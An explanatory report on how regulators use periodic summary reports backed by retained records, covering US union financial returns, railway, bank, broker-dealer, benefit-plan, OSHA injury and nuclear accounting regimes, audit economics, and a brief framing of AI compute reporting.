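# Summary reports backed by records kept for examination: how regulators use them, and how they could apply to AI compute and deployments

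## What a summary report with retained records is

Many laws require a firm to send a regulator a summary report at fixed intervals and to keep the detailed records behind it, which officials may ask to see. Income tax returns work this way, as do many of the reports that banks, factories and employers file. The regulator reads every firm's summary but examines the records of only a few. Because no firm knows in advance whether its records will be examined, each has a reason to make its summary match them. Recent AI rules use parts of this arrangement.

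In its complete form the arrangement has five parts:

1. A summary report, meaning a periodic statement of totals or conclusions that the firm sends to the regulator or publishes.
2. A certification, in which a named officer signs that the report is true and complete.
3. A duty to keep the underlying records (the entries, documents or logs from which the firm made the report) for a fixed time, the retention period.
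4. A right of examination, which lets officials review those records at the firm or from copies that it hands over.
5. A penalty for a false report, and also for false or missing records.

The parts depend on one another. The right to examine a firm's records and the firm's duty to keep them are each of little use without the other, since an examiner can't check papers that the firm threw away after a month. Without a signature, there may be no particular person who is responsible for a false total.

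### The annual return of an American union

All five parts appear in the annual financial return that American labour unions file under the *Labor-Management Reporting and Disclosure Act of 1959*. Congress passed the Act after a Senate committee under Senator John McClellan began investigating racketeering and corruption in unions in 1957. The preamble to the Department of Labor's *Labor Organization Annual Financial Reports* (2026), the latest rule revising the forms, describes what lawmakers expected of the returns. The Senate report on the bill compared publicity to a searchlight and called it "a strong deterrent". According to the House report, the information was meant to reach union members first, then the government and, through the Secretary of Labor, the public.

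Section 201(b) of the Act sets out what the summary must contain. The union reports its assets and liabilities at the start and end of the year, its receipts and their sources, and what it paid to each officer and to each employee who received more than $10,000. It also lists loans to businesses, loans above $250 to any officer, employee or member, and its other spending by category. The union must file within ninety days after the end of its fiscal year. The Office of Labor-Management Standards, the branch of the Department of Labor that administers the Act, states in its *General Instructions* for the main form that the law allows no extension.

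The union's president and treasurer, or the corresponding officers, both sign the return. Their signatures make them personally responsible for filing it and for any statement in it that they know to be false. The instructions go slightly further than the statute and hold the signers responsible for the return's "accuracy". But the criminal provisions cover only knowing or wilful violations, so a treasurer who adds up a column wrongly in good faith commits no crime under them.

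As codified, Section 206 requires everyone who files a return to keep records in enough detail that the return can be "verified, explained, or clarified", and checked for accuracy and completeness. These include vouchers, worksheets, receipts and applicable resolutions. A receipt can verify that a payment took place, but a worksheet is needed to explain why the treasurer counted it as administration, and a resolution to show that the union's board had approved it. The instructions add electronic documents, including the software a union used to complete and read the return, presumably because examiners can't read electronic records without the right software.

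The union must keep its records for at least five years after it files the return. Because it has up to ninety days after the fiscal year ends to file, it may have to keep a receipt for a payment made on the first day of that year for about six years and three months.

Under section 601, the Secretary of Labor may investigate when he believes it necessary to determine whether someone has violated the Act or is about to. He may enter premises, inspect records and accounts, question people, and compel witnesses and documents. The Act also allows a union member with just cause to examine the books needed to verify the return, sue the union and its officers for access, and recover a lawyer's fee if the court allows it.

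Under section 209, a person who knowingly makes a false statement of a material fact in the return, or knowingly omits one, faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The same maximum applies to a person who wilfully makes a false entry in the records, or wilfully conceals, withholds or destroys them. If the penalty for destroying records were lower than the penalty for a false return, a treasurer with something to hide would have a reason to destroy them. For cases that fall short of a crime, section 210 lets the Secretary bring a civil action and seek an injunction.

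The summary's level of detail depends on the union's size, because under section 208 the Secretary must provide simpler reports where a detailed one would be unduly burdensome. The Office of Labor-Management Standards' fact sheet on the latest revision, *Form LM-2 Long Form Rulemaking* (2026), gives new limits for fiscal years that begin on or after 1 July 2026. The old limits still apply to earlier fiscal years.

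| Form | Annual receipts, fiscal years beginning before 1 July 2026 | Annual receipts, fiscal years beginning on or after 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LM-2 Long Form | did not exist | $40 million or more |
| LM-2 | $250,000 or more | $350,000 to under $40 million |
| LM-3 | $10,000 to under $250,000 | $25,000 to under $350,000 |
| LM-4 | under $10,000 | under $25,000 |

The first full-year returns on the new forms will cover years ending in June 2027, so unions are still filing on the old ones. Unions dislike the change, and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, sued the Department over it on 10 June 2026. The National Law Review's *Unions Sue DOL After Being "Blindsided" By Changes to Financial Disclosure Requirements* (2026) cites the Department's estimate that the Long Form, with its 32 schedules, will take nearly 500 hours to complete. *DOL Prevails Over AFL-CIO's Union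 Disclosure Rule Challenge* (Brill, 2026) reports that a federal judge in Washington ruled for the Department in November.

The new rule removes one item from the LM-2 because investigators could not verify it. Since 2003, unions had estimated what share of each officer's working time went to bargaining, politics, administration and other activities. In 2019, field investigators told the Department of Labor that they could neither audit nor enforce these percentages. One field office called the item "unverifiable disclosure information" and another called it a ballpark guess. Officers certified the percentages and faced penalties for false statements, as they did for the rest of the return, but examiners had nothing dependable to compare the percentages with. A certified number of that kind makes a report longer without giving anyone more to check.

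### How it differs from other forms of reporting

A regulator could instead demand the records themselves. It would then hold a copy that the firm could not later alter, and it could search every firm's records at once. But it would also have to store, protect and interpret them all.

Under event reporting, by contrast, a firm notifies the regulator of an accident or a data breach only when the event passes a reporting threshold, the size or severity at which the duty begins. If the firm sends nothing, the regulator cannot tell whether there was no reportable event or the firm concealed one. A periodic return is due either way, so a missing return is a violation the regulator can see. A periodic return can also cover specific events. In Item 13 of the main union form, for example, the union must state whether it discovered any loss or shortage of funds during the year.

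Whether a report is public is separate from whether anyone can check it. Union returns are public, and the Department posts those filed since 2000 on its website, but the union keeps the vouchers and ledgers. Tax returns are also backed by records, but they are confidential. A company may publish a promotional annual statement with no duty to keep supporting records.

An audit is a review of the records by an outside party who is not a government official, usually an accountant. Lawmakers can add an audit to the arrangement, but it is optional. Under the LM-2 instructions, a union that attaches a subsidiary's own annual report, instead of merging the figures into its return, must include an independent accountant's signed statement. The Office of Labor-Management Standards calls its visits "compliance audits", but they are examinations, because government investigators carry them out.

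### Why regulators accept a summary

The simplest reason is that there are far more firms than officials. In fiscal 2024, 20,547 unions filed one of the three forms, according to *Labor Organization Oversight* (2025), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Office of Labor-Management Standards (OLMS), which receives the forms, had a budget for 208 full-time employees in fiscal 2023, and those employees also investigate disputed union elections. Its annual report for fiscal 2025 (OLMS 2026) counted 327 compliance audits, about 1.6 per cent of the number of filers. If the office chose unions at random, each could expect an audit about once every 63 years.

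The office uses complaints from members and patterns in the summary returns to choose which unions to examine, rather than choosing at random. Investigators told the Department of Labor that they had picked unions for examination because the unions categorised spending in odd ways. They rated the requirement to itemise payments of $5,000 or more as the most useful of the changes made in 2003. If the summaries had too little detail to raise suspicion, the office would have to rely almost entirely on complaints.

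Another reason is confidentiality, since a union does not want an employer to read its organising plans or its position in a coming negotiation. The form introduced in 2003 gave unions a procedure to avoid itemising payments if doing so would reveal this information or endanger someone's health or safety. Section 206 has no matching exception, so unions must still keep the records behind those payments for examination. One investigator complained that the procedure let unions hide transactions on the pretext of protecting strategy, while others accepted that some disclosures could do real harm.

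Keeping records for examination also saves work on both sides. A union needs ledgers and receipts to run its affairs anyway, and keeping them takes less work than preparing every one for submission. But a summary can itself grow until much of this saving is gone, and the 500 hours for the Long Form are a sign of that risk. In 2009 the Department rescinded an earlier expansion of the form before any union had filed under it, partly because it thought the government had not weighed the benefits against the burden.

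### The central weakness

The firm both writes the summary and holds the records used to check it. In a small union, one person may do both. During the 2019 canvass, a regional director at the Office of Labor-Management Standards pointed out that the person embezzling the money is often the person who completes the return. The director objected to Item 13, which asked whether the union had "discovered" a loss or shortage. A thief does not discover their own theft, and so could argue that answering "no" was literally true. The director wanted the form to ask whether the union had *experienced* a loss. The 2026 revision makes clear that the signers must report a shortage if they are aware of one.

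The office's annual report for fiscal 2025 describes two convictions that illustrate the problem. The treasurer of a steelworkers' local in Ohio took about $167,000 through 120 cash withdrawals, 28 transfers to his own account and 78 cheques to himself, and left them out of the union's annual returns. An examiner could have found the omissions by comparing the returns with the bank account. The treasurer of a postal workers' local in Pennsylvania, who wrote at least 137 unauthorised cheques to herself, pleaded guilty to both false reporting and keeping false records. An examiner may find no discrepancy between a return and the books if someone has falsified both.

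To reconcile a summary report, an examiner checks that the detailed records add up to the reported total, and then that they agree with an independent source. The second check matters more when someone is determined to lie, because they usually can't alter the independent source. A union treasurer, for example, cannot edit the bank's own list of the cheques it has paid. Where no outsider holds such a list, an examiner can still test whether a firm's records are consistent with each other, but it is much harder to test whether they are true. Summaries can also mislead without any false entry, for instance by offsetting one amount against another.

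Honest neglect is probably more common than theft. The GAO read all 172 letters that closed the Office of Labor-Management Standards' compliance audits in 2023 and found that most of the audits had turned up reporting and recordkeeping violations. Poor documentation of credit card expenses was cited in 46 of the letters. The audited unions are not a representative sample, because the office chooses them partly on the basis of complaints and suspicious filings. The office's response is more troubling than the violation rate, because for recordkeeping violations it relies mainly on unions' promises to do better, and it had not assessed whether they kept those promises. The office reports that it resolved 84.71 per cent of the violations it found in fiscal 2025 through voluntary compliance, against a target of 74 per cent. If a promise can count as a resolution, the figure is little help in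 predicting whether those unions will keep their receipts in future.

Between October 2020 and September 2025, the office obtained convictions of 255 people for fraud, embezzlement and other crimes involving union funds. The Department of Labor credits information from the returns "and other sources" but does not separate the two, so it is unclear how many of these cases began with a return.

### Terms of AI computation

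An AI firm that reported its computing in this way would also hold most of the evidence. AI firms use accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres. Computing is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication. Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum calculating speed that a job achieves. Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and inference runs the finished model to produce output. If 1,000 accelerators, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, run for 30 days at 40 per cent utilisation, they perform about 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. An examiner could not tell from that total how much of the work was training and how much was inference, and would probably start with the firm's own job logs to find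 out.

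## What the statutes and rules require

Congress had tried a similar arrangement on the railways before the union law of 1959. The *Hepburn Act of 1906* gave the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal agency that regulated railway rates, the power to decide how railways kept their accounts and the right to read them at any time. Before the Act, the ICC could call for annual reports, as it had since 1887, and demand papers during an inquiry. But it had no standing access to the books, so a railway that paid a secret rebate to a favoured shipper could record it under a harmless heading.

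The Act rewrote section 20 of the 1887 law. Each railway had to send the ICC a sworn report by 30 September on its capital, debts, dividends, earnings and expenses for the year to 30 June. The ICC could prescribe the form of all the accounts behind the report and send examiners to inspect them. These powers covered traffic records as well as financial ones, so an examiner could compare what a shipper had paid with what the railway had carried for that shipper.

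The Act also made it unlawful for a railway to keep any accounts other than those the ICC had prescribed or approved. People who falsify accounts often keep a true set too, if only to run the business, and the Act made keeping that second set an offence in itself. None of the current regimes below goes that far. The 1906 text set no retention period but made wilful destruction of records a crime, so in principle railways had to keep every ticket stub forever. Congress later let the ICC specify which records they could destroy and when.

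### Six regimes now in force

Every federally insured American bank files a call report each quarter. The report gives the bank's balance sheet and income, with schedules on matters such as overdue loans and capital.

Three Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules cover record-keeping and reporting by broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Rule 17a-3 lists the records a firm must make, rule 17a-4 sets how and for how long it must store them, and rule 17a-5 requires financial reports.

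Employee benefit plans, such as company pension funds, file an annual return under the *Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974* (ERISA). Section 107 of that Act, reproduced in OpenJurist's *29 USC 1027*, repeats the union law's recordkeeping language almost word for word.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Department of Labor, requires many employers to log injuries and total them once a year. Banks send suspicious activity reports to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. States without nuclear weapons account for their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under its model agreement, INFCIRC/153.

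| Regime | Summary report | Underlying records | Retention period and form | Certification | Who may examine, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways (Hepburn Act, 1906) | Annual report on capital, debts, earnings and expenses | Accounts of money and traffic | No period in the 1906 text; only accounts the ICC had prescribed or approved | Oath | ICC examiners, at all times |
| Bank call reports | Quarterly balance sheet, income and schedules | Ledgers and working papers | Three years for records that verify the deposit insurance assessment, longer in a dispute; no set format | An officer, plus two or three directors | Federal and state bank examiners; no fixed deadline |
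| Broker-dealers (rules 17a-3, 17a-4, 17a-5) | Monthly or quarterly financial reports; audited annual report | Trade records, ledgers, orders, capital computations | Six years for the main ledgers, three for many other records; electronic records in write-once form or with an audit trail | An authorised officer swears to or affirms the annual financial report | SEC and self-regulatory bodies; "promptly" |
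| Benefit plans (ERISA section 107) | Annual return on assets, income and spending | Vouchers, worksheets, receipts, resolutions | At least six years after filing; no set format | Plan administrator, under penalty of perjury | Department of Labor; no fixed deadline |
| Workplace injuries (OSHA) | Form 300A, the annual totals | Form 300, the log; Form 301, the incident report | Five years after the end of the calendar year; OSHA's forms or equivalents | A company executive | OSHA, federal health investigators and state agencies; four business hours |
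| Suspicious activity reports | A report on each suspicious transaction or pattern | A copy of the report and its supporting documents | Five years after filing; originals or business-record equivalents | No certification by a named officer | FinCEN, law enforcement and bank supervisors; on request |
| Nuclear material (INFCIRC/153) | Reports of inventory changes; a material balance after each stocktaking | Accounting and operating records for each area of a plant | At least five years; in a form that inspectors can readily examine | None by a named officer; the state is responsible | IAEA inspectors; usually 24 hours' to a week's notice |

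A bank files a suspicious activity report only when it detects something suspicious, generally within 30 days, rather than on a regular schedule. The report consists of standard fields and a written account of what looked wrong. The statements, cheques and emails behind it stay with the bank, but FinCEN's rule treats them as if the bank had filed them with the report, so FinCEN and the police can ask for them without a subpoena. The rule also requires the bank to identify the supporting documents as such when it files, so an investigator who calls four years later doesn't have to rely on someone's memory of which papers mattered.

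Nuclear accounting is the only one of the six in which the report itself contains a test of the records. Plant operators keep the records, a national authority compiles the reports, and the IAEA receives them. After each stocktaking the authority reports a quantity known as material unaccounted for:

Material unaccounted for = (opening physical inventory + increases − decreases) − closing physical inventory

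Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of uranium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. Its books should show 520 kg. If the operator measures 518 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. The gap may come from measurement error or material left in the pipes, or someone may have taken the uranium. IAEA inspectors compare the plant's reports with its records, and can compare one plant's reported shipments with another's reported receipts. They can also measure the uranium themselves, which gives them an independent source, as the bank's statement does for a union's examiner.

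### Retention, signatures and access

Under section 107 of ERISA, the retention period is six years and, as in the union law, runs from the day of filing. A plan whose year ends in December 2026 and that files on the normal deadline, 31 July 2027, must keep a receipt dated 1 January 2026 until the end of July 2033. Plans that are exempt from filing, such as small plans, must also keep their records for six years, counted from the date the return would have been due. Read literally, though, the six-year period never begins for a plan that should have filed and never did.

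OSHA's retention period starts at the end of the calendar year. Employers must therefore keep records of a March 2026 injury until the end of 2031, according to *Retention and updating* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

Rule 17a-4 requires broker-dealers to keep their main ledgers and trade records for six years. They need to keep the working papers behind their net capital, the firm's cushion against losses, for only three. The Code of Federal Regulations (2011) already listed trial balances, capital computations and branch office reconciliations among the three-year records. After three years, an examiner may still have the trade records but not the worksheet showing how the firm calculated a reported figure from them.

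The people who sign these reports certify different things. In a call report, a bank officer declares that the report is true and correct to the best of his or her knowledge and belief. At least two directors (three for a national bank) then attest that they have examined it and believe the same. OSHA's *Annual summary* rule requires an executive to certify that he or she has examined the log and reasonably believes, based on knowledge of how the company recorded the information, that the summary is correct and complete. The executive must be an owner (in a sole proprietorship or partnership), a corporate officer, the most senior official at the site or that official's immediate superior, so the clerk who keeps the log can't certify the summary.

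OSHA sets the most exact deadline for producing records. Its rule *Providing records to government representatives* requires an employer to hand over copies within four business hours of a request. If an inspector asks at 3 p.m. and the office is open from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m., the copies are due at 11 a.m. the next business day. An employer whose records are in another time zone may use the business hours of the office that holds them. The deadline leaves little time to rewrite five years of logs after a request, but an employer who expects an inspection could rewrite them beforehand.

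The *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001* gives banks 120 hours to answer a federal supervisor's request for information about money-laundering controls or a customer's account. Broker-dealers must produce records "promptly", a less definite deadline. Ordinary bank examinations need no such deadline because examiners visit most banks every 12 to 18 months. ERISA protects plans by barring the Department of Labor from requiring them to submit their books more than once in 12 months, unless the department has reasonable cause to suspect a violation.

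IAEA inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection at plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere. The model agreement also lets them make some routine inspections unannounced.

### One injury, from incident form to annual total

In an invented case, a worker at a warehouse with 160 employees is pulling a loaded pallet jack (a low hand truck) down a wet ramp at 5.40 one morning in March 2026. He was hired six days earlier and started this shift at eight the previous evening. The load shifts, and the jack rolls over his left foot and breaks a bone. He spends 12 days at home and then 20 days on light duties.

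The employer has seven calendar days to decide whether the case is recordable. Work-related fractures are always recordable. If the worker had needed only a bandage and a cold pack, the treatment would count as first aid according to OSHA's booklet of forms, and the injury would not appear on any of the three forms. Employers with ten or fewer employees don't normally keep the forms.

For each recordable case, the employer fills in Form 301, then adds a line to the log on Form 300. At the end of the year, the employer totals the log's columns to make Form 300A.

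| Fact | Form 301, incident report | Form 300, log | Form 300A, annual summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired six days earlier | Yes | No | No |
| Began work at 8 p.m., injured at 5.40 a.m. | Yes | No | No |
| Pulling a loaded jack down a wet ramp when the load shifted | Yes | No | No |
| Worker's name | Yes | Yes | No |
| Broken bone in left foot; pallet jack | Yes | Yes | No |
| Date of injury | Yes | Yes | Year only |
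| Job title; place in the warehouse | No separate field | Yes | No |
| 12 days away, 20 days on light duties | No | Yes | Only within the year's totals |
| Average number of employees; total hours worked | No | No | Yes |

Most of the explanation is lost in the first step, from the incident report to the log. OSHA's *Injury and Illness Incident Report* (Form 301) has fields for when the employee began work, when the event happened and what the employee was doing just before. A safety inspector would want to know that this worker was new and in the tenth hour of a night shift, and that the ramp was wet. The log has no columns for these details, only for a short description of the injury, the part of the body and the object that caused it.

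In some cases, such as injuries involving a sexual assault or a contaminated needle, the log also omits the employee's name. The employer writes "privacy case" instead and keeps a separate confidential list of names.

The log also simplifies outcomes by putting each case in a single column for its most serious result: death, days away from work, job transfer or restriction, or other. The warehouse worker had both days away and restricted work, so he counts as a days-away case. He is not included in the year's number of restricted-work cases, although his 20 restricted days are included in the total of such days. Employers may also stop counting a worker's days at 180, so a 300-day absence can appear in the log as 180 days.

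The second step removes all information about individuals. If the warehouse reports five days-away cases and 60 days away from work, all five workers may have missed 12 days each, or one may have missed 56 and the others one each. A back strain from a fall and a broken foot both count toward the total for "injuries". OSHA had planned to give disorders of the muscles and joints their own column in the log, but withdrew the plan in July 2025.

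The summary does add one useful thing, the total hours worked, which makes workplaces of different sizes comparable. OSHA's booklet gives the formula:

Recordable case rate = number of recordable cases × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 hours represent 100 employees working 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. If the warehouse had nine recordable cases in 300,000 hours, its rate is 6 per 100 full-time workers. An examiner can compare the hours with the payroll, and the nine cases with the lines in the log. Neither comparison would reveal an injury that nobody wrote down, and researchers have needed outside sources to estimate how many go unrecorded.

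An honest employer's log and annual summary can lawfully stop matching. During the five years, the employer must add newly discovered injuries to the old log and correct the classification of cases that have changed, but it need not update the summary or the incident reports. If the warehouse discovers in 2027 that it missed an injury from 2026, its log will show ten cases and its summary nine. An examiner who finds the mismatch in 2029 has to work out whether the warehouse discovered the tenth injury late or left it out of the total on purpose. The form has no column for the date of an entry. The regulation also lets employers remove the old version of a corrected entry instead of lining it out, and OSHA's instructions for paper logs allow correction fluid.

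### Why OSHA asked for the detailed forms

The five days-away cases would give OSHA a reason to look at the warehouse, but OSHA couldn't tell from them whether to send someone who knows about chemicals or ramps. It could demand the log and incident reports, but only from one workplace at a time. Since 2016, OSHA has changed its position twice on whether employers should routinely submit these records.

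OSHA's *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2016) required workplaces with 250 or more employees to submit information from all three forms every year. OSHA set a first deadline of 1 July 2018 for the detailed forms, 300 and 301, but never enforced it, as Lanham, Duvall and Vitris report in *OSHA Finalizes Rule Rescinding Electronic Submission of Certain Injury and Illness Records*. *Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2019) withdrew the requirement to send those two forms because OSHA feared that private details about workers could become public once the government held them. Employers still had to keep both forms at the workplace, where OSHA could obtain them when needed, so the 2019 rule restored the usual arrangement of summary reports and retained records.

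In 2022 OSHA proposed to collect the details again, this time from workplaces with 100 or more employees in designated industries with high injury rates. It adopted the plan in *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2023). OSHA argued that it could use totals to find workplaces with many injuries, but needed details of each case to see which hazards caused them and direct inspections and advice at those hazards. It also planned to publish much of the data, so that workers, employers and researchers could look for patterns across firms.

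It answered the privacy objection by collecting less and removing identifying details before publication. Employers leave out the worker's name and address, the doctor's name and the place of treatment. A colleague could probably still recognise the worker from the remaining details, for example that he was new and broke his foot on the loading ramp in March.

The rule remains in force. The eCFR's *Electronic submission of Employer Identification Number (EIN) and injury and illness records*, in its text of July 2026, has three groups of workplaces that must submit every year:

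- those with 20 to 249 employees in listed industries, which send Form 300A
- those with 250 or more employees in any industry that must keep records, which also send Form 300A
- those with 100 or more employees in a shorter list of industries, which send information from Forms 300 and 301 as well.

The invented warehouse is in the last group because warehousing is on the shorter list. Other employers send their records only if OSHA asks for them.

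Data for 2026 are due by 2 March 2027 (Occupational Health & Safety, *Court Ruling Shows a Hard Copy Form 300A Doesn't Replace Required Online*, December 2026). Keeping a record and sending it are separate duties. The article describes a Michigan company, Triangle Associates, that kept a paper copy of its 2021 summary but did not file it online. State officials fined it $600, and a county court upheld the penalty in May 2025.

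No repeal appears imminent. The law firm Orr & Reno listed the 30 items in OSHA's July 2026 regulatory agenda, and none concerns the submission of injury records.

On 21 July 2026, however, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi narrowed what employers must record, holding that Congress had not authorised OSHA to require records of work-related mental illness. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates OSHA Rule Requiring Employers to Record Work-Related Mental Illnesses* explains that the court struck down the provision itself, so OSHA would struggle to enforce it anywhere in the country. The court left open whether employers should revise old logs. If only some do, different firms' totals for the same year may no longer be comparable.

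The ruling may also encourage challenges to OSHA's other reporting duties. Under the statute, the government must require employers to keep accurate records and "make periodic reports". National Law Review's *5th Circuit May Have Opened Door to New Challenges to OSHA's Incident-Reporting* suggests that employers could use that wording to challenge the rule requiring them to report a death within eight hours. The annual submission looks safer from that argument because it is plainly periodic.

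### Records that show when someone has changed them

Stockbrokers can't correct their records as freely as employers can correct injury logs. Before the SEC amended rule 17a-4 in 2022, a firm that stored its required records electronically had to use a "write once, read many" format, which prevents anyone from overwriting or erasing a record until its retention period ends. Firms may now use either write-once storage or an ordinary system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail, according to a summary by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees most American broker-dealers (FINRA 2022).

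An "audit trail" here is a history of changes to a record, and it doesn't require an outside auditor. The trail must include every modification or deletion of any part of the record, the date and time of each action and, where applicable, the identity of the person who took it. It must also include any other information needed to recreate the original. According to SEC staff guidance, this last requirement is the central condition of the new option.

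Suppose a trader takes a customer's order at 10.02 and later wants it to look as if it arrived at 9.58, before the price rose. In write-once storage, the 10.02 record can't be changed, and any correction is stored as a separate record. With an audit trail, the trader may be able to change the current version to 9.58, but the system keeps the 10.02 version, the time of the change and the name of the user who made it.

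The SEC allowed the alternative mainly for practical reasons. When it adopted the amendments, the SEC (2022) acknowledged that many firms ran a separate write-once archive only to satisfy the rule and did their daily business on other systems. Examiners can find live records easier to use than archived copies. Firms have had to comply with the amended rule since 3 May 2023.

The amendments also removed an early check. Broker-dealers no longer have to notify their examining authority before using an electronic recordkeeping system, as SEC guidance confirms, and they no longer have to represent to that authority that the system meets the rule's conditions. Examiners may therefore learn that an audit trail is incomplete only when they need it.

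The rule requires either a senior executive or an outside company with access to the electronic records to undertake in writing to give them to regulators if the firm does not. An outside company gives better protection if the executive is involved in fraud.

INFCIRC/153 similarly requires a plant's accounting records for nuclear material to include all adjustments and corrections to its inventories, so an inspector can see both a corrected figure and the correction that produced it. It does not specify what technology the plant must use to keep these records.

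Neither approach prevents a record from being false from the start. If the trader enters 9.58 as the time of an order that arrived at 10.02, write-once storage will preserve the false time. The audit trail may show when he created the entry, which would expose him if he claimed to have made it at 9.58. But the SEC applies the trail only to the final records that its rules require, not to earlier drafts, so a firm can settle on a false version before the trail begins. To catch that, an examiner would need a source outside the firm, such as the customer's telephone bill or the exchange's record of the trade.

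## What economic models say about checking reports

No regulator can check every trade against an exchange's records, because each check takes an examiner's time. Economists have studied how few reports a regulator can check while still giving firms a reason to tell the truth, and which ones it should check. They usually call these checks audits, even when government officials carry them out.

### When a penalty is large enough

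Suppose a firm would gain $10 million from a false report. It compares that gain with the penalty it can expect on average, and the lie stops paying when

Chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from the lie

If a lie gains a firm $10 million and the penalty is $50 million, the regulator has to catch at least one such lie in five to deter it. If the penalty is $20 million, the regulator has to catch at least half. A maximum penalty of $1 million can't deter the lie, because even a firm that is certain to be penalized keeps $9 million. If the law also made the firm hand back the gain, the firm would pay $11 million when caught, but the regulator would still have to catch at least 10 lies in every 11.

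*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) starts from the same condition and uses an argument that the economist Gary Becker made in 1968. Examinations cost money, while fines cost society little to impose, so a regulator can raise the fine and examine fewer firms without weakening deterrence. A 10 per cent chance of a $100 million fine deters as well as a 50 per cent chance of a $20 million fine. In the paper's basic model, the best fine is therefore the largest one the offender can pay. A subsidiary with $1 million in assets has little reason to care whether the statute allows a fine of $2 million or $100 million, because it could not pay either in full.

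Small fines and rare examinations together deter very little. Filing a false union return carries a fine of up to $10,000, and the Office of Labor-Management Standards audits about 1.6 per cent of unions a year. If it chose unions at random and always detected false returns, the expected fine would be at most about $160. The threat of prison and the office's practice of selecting suspicious returns presumably deter more than the fine does.

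The condition also assumes that firms know the odds and the penalty, though Kaplow and Shavell accept that some people underestimate both. It treats the firm as a single person, whereas Angelucci and Han's work on corporate crime considers penalties for firms and employees separately. A manager whose bonus depends on a false figure may report it even if the firm will lose money on average, because the firm pays the fine. Certification by a named officer helps because it puts some of the penalty on the person who signs.

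### Which reports to check

In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) analysed a deal in which only one side knows the outcome and the other can learn it only through a costly check. Economists call this problem costly state verification. In one example, a firm raises money from an investor for a project. The firm knows what the project earned, but the investor learns this only if the firm pays for a check.

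If the investor doesn't check, the firm will report whatever earnings require the smallest payment. The payment therefore has to be the same for every report that isn't checked. When the project earns too little to cover that payment, the firm asks for a check and pays less. Townsend showed that under certain conditions the best contract has the investor check all outcomes below some level and none above it. It works like a bond, with a fixed payment in normal times and a costly bankruptcy if the firm can't pay.

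A regulator can apply the same reasoning by checking the reports that a liar would most like to file, such as low incomes for income tax and low injury counts for workplace safety. When people report in order to receive something, a liar would rather file a high claim. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) studies that case with an authority that can check only some claimants. Its best scheme also includes random checks aimed at particular reports.

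Townsend's contract requires a check of every low report, but he also showed that random checks can be better. If a firm would lose everything when a check exposed a lie, the two sides can agree to check only some low reports, with a probability just high enough to deter lying, and save the cost of the other checks. Townsend called this result a "major criticism" of the fixed scheme.

*Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) works out what efficient random checks look like for a tax collector. In its numerical example, each person has wealth of 1, 2 or 3 units, and a check costs 1 unit. The collector's best schedule is as follows.

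| Reported wealth | Share of people | Payment if unchecked | Chance of a check | Payment if a check confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 25% | 2 | 20% | 0 |
| 3 | 25% | 2.2 | 0% | Not applicable |

Anyone caught lying in a check loses everything. A person with 3 units who reports honestly pays 2.2 and keeps 0.8. If she reports 2, she has an 80 per cent chance of keeping 1 unit, and if she reports 1, she has a 40 per cent chance of keeping 2. Either lie leaves her with 0.8 on average, so she gains nothing by lying. After paying for checks, the collector raises 1.1 units per person. It would raise only 1.0 if it checked everyone who reported 1 and charged everyone else 2 units.

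Nobody checks the highest report, because nobody gains by making it falsely. An honest person with 2 units gets a full refund after a check. Real tax authorities don't do this, but in the model the refund makes honesty more attractive without making any lie more attractive, because only honest people can receive it.

Border and Sobel assume that people care only about their average result and that a check always reveals the truth. If people also dislike risk, honest ones still prefer a check to no check, but Border and Sobel did not know whether the chance of a check should still fall steadily as reported wealth rises. The assumption of perfect checks is less realistic. Scotchmer and Slemrod (1988) pointed out that the tax code is vague in its details and auditors' judgements vary, so the taxable income an auditor finds depends partly on chance. An honest taxpayer may therefore fail an audit,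 and an honest firm could fail a check for the same reason if its summary report had to include a quantity that the rules did not clearly define.

### Why the regulator has to commit itself

In Border and Sobel's example, everyone tells the truth and the collector knows it. Each check costs 1 unit, uncovers no lies and may lead to a refund, so once the reports have arrived, the collector would do better to cancel the checks. But if people expect it to cancel them, they will lie. The scheme therefore works only if the collector can commit to the checks before the reports arrive.

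Border and Sobel suggest that villagers might never trust brigands who promised to search a house and then take nothing. To be believed, the brigands could swear by a vindictive god whom everyone feared, or set up a bureaucracy whose staff had their own reasons to keep checking. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) formalizes the second idea. It shows that a government can hand its tax audits to a manager, reward the manager according to publicly observable totals, and do as well as if it had fully committed itself to an audit policy.

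*Contracting under Ex Post Moral Hazard and Non-Commitment* finds that when an insurer cannot commit to checking claims, policyholders do best by misreporting some of the time. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, adds that outsiders can hardly tell whether an authority is following a random policy or how much effort it puts into each audit. A regulator can partly address this by publishing how many examinations it makes. The Office of Labor-Management Standards does so in its annual report, though unions can't tell from the number how thorough the audits were.

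### Rewarding firms that report themselves

Kaplow and Shavell's main conclusion is that when a firm admits a violation before anyone examines it, the regulator should charge it the penalty it would expect if it kept quiet, or slightly less. If the fine is $1 million and the chance of an examination is 10 per cent, the charge for admitting the violation is about $100,000. A firm that breaks the rule then expects to pay about $100,000 whether or not it confesses, so deterrence stays the same.

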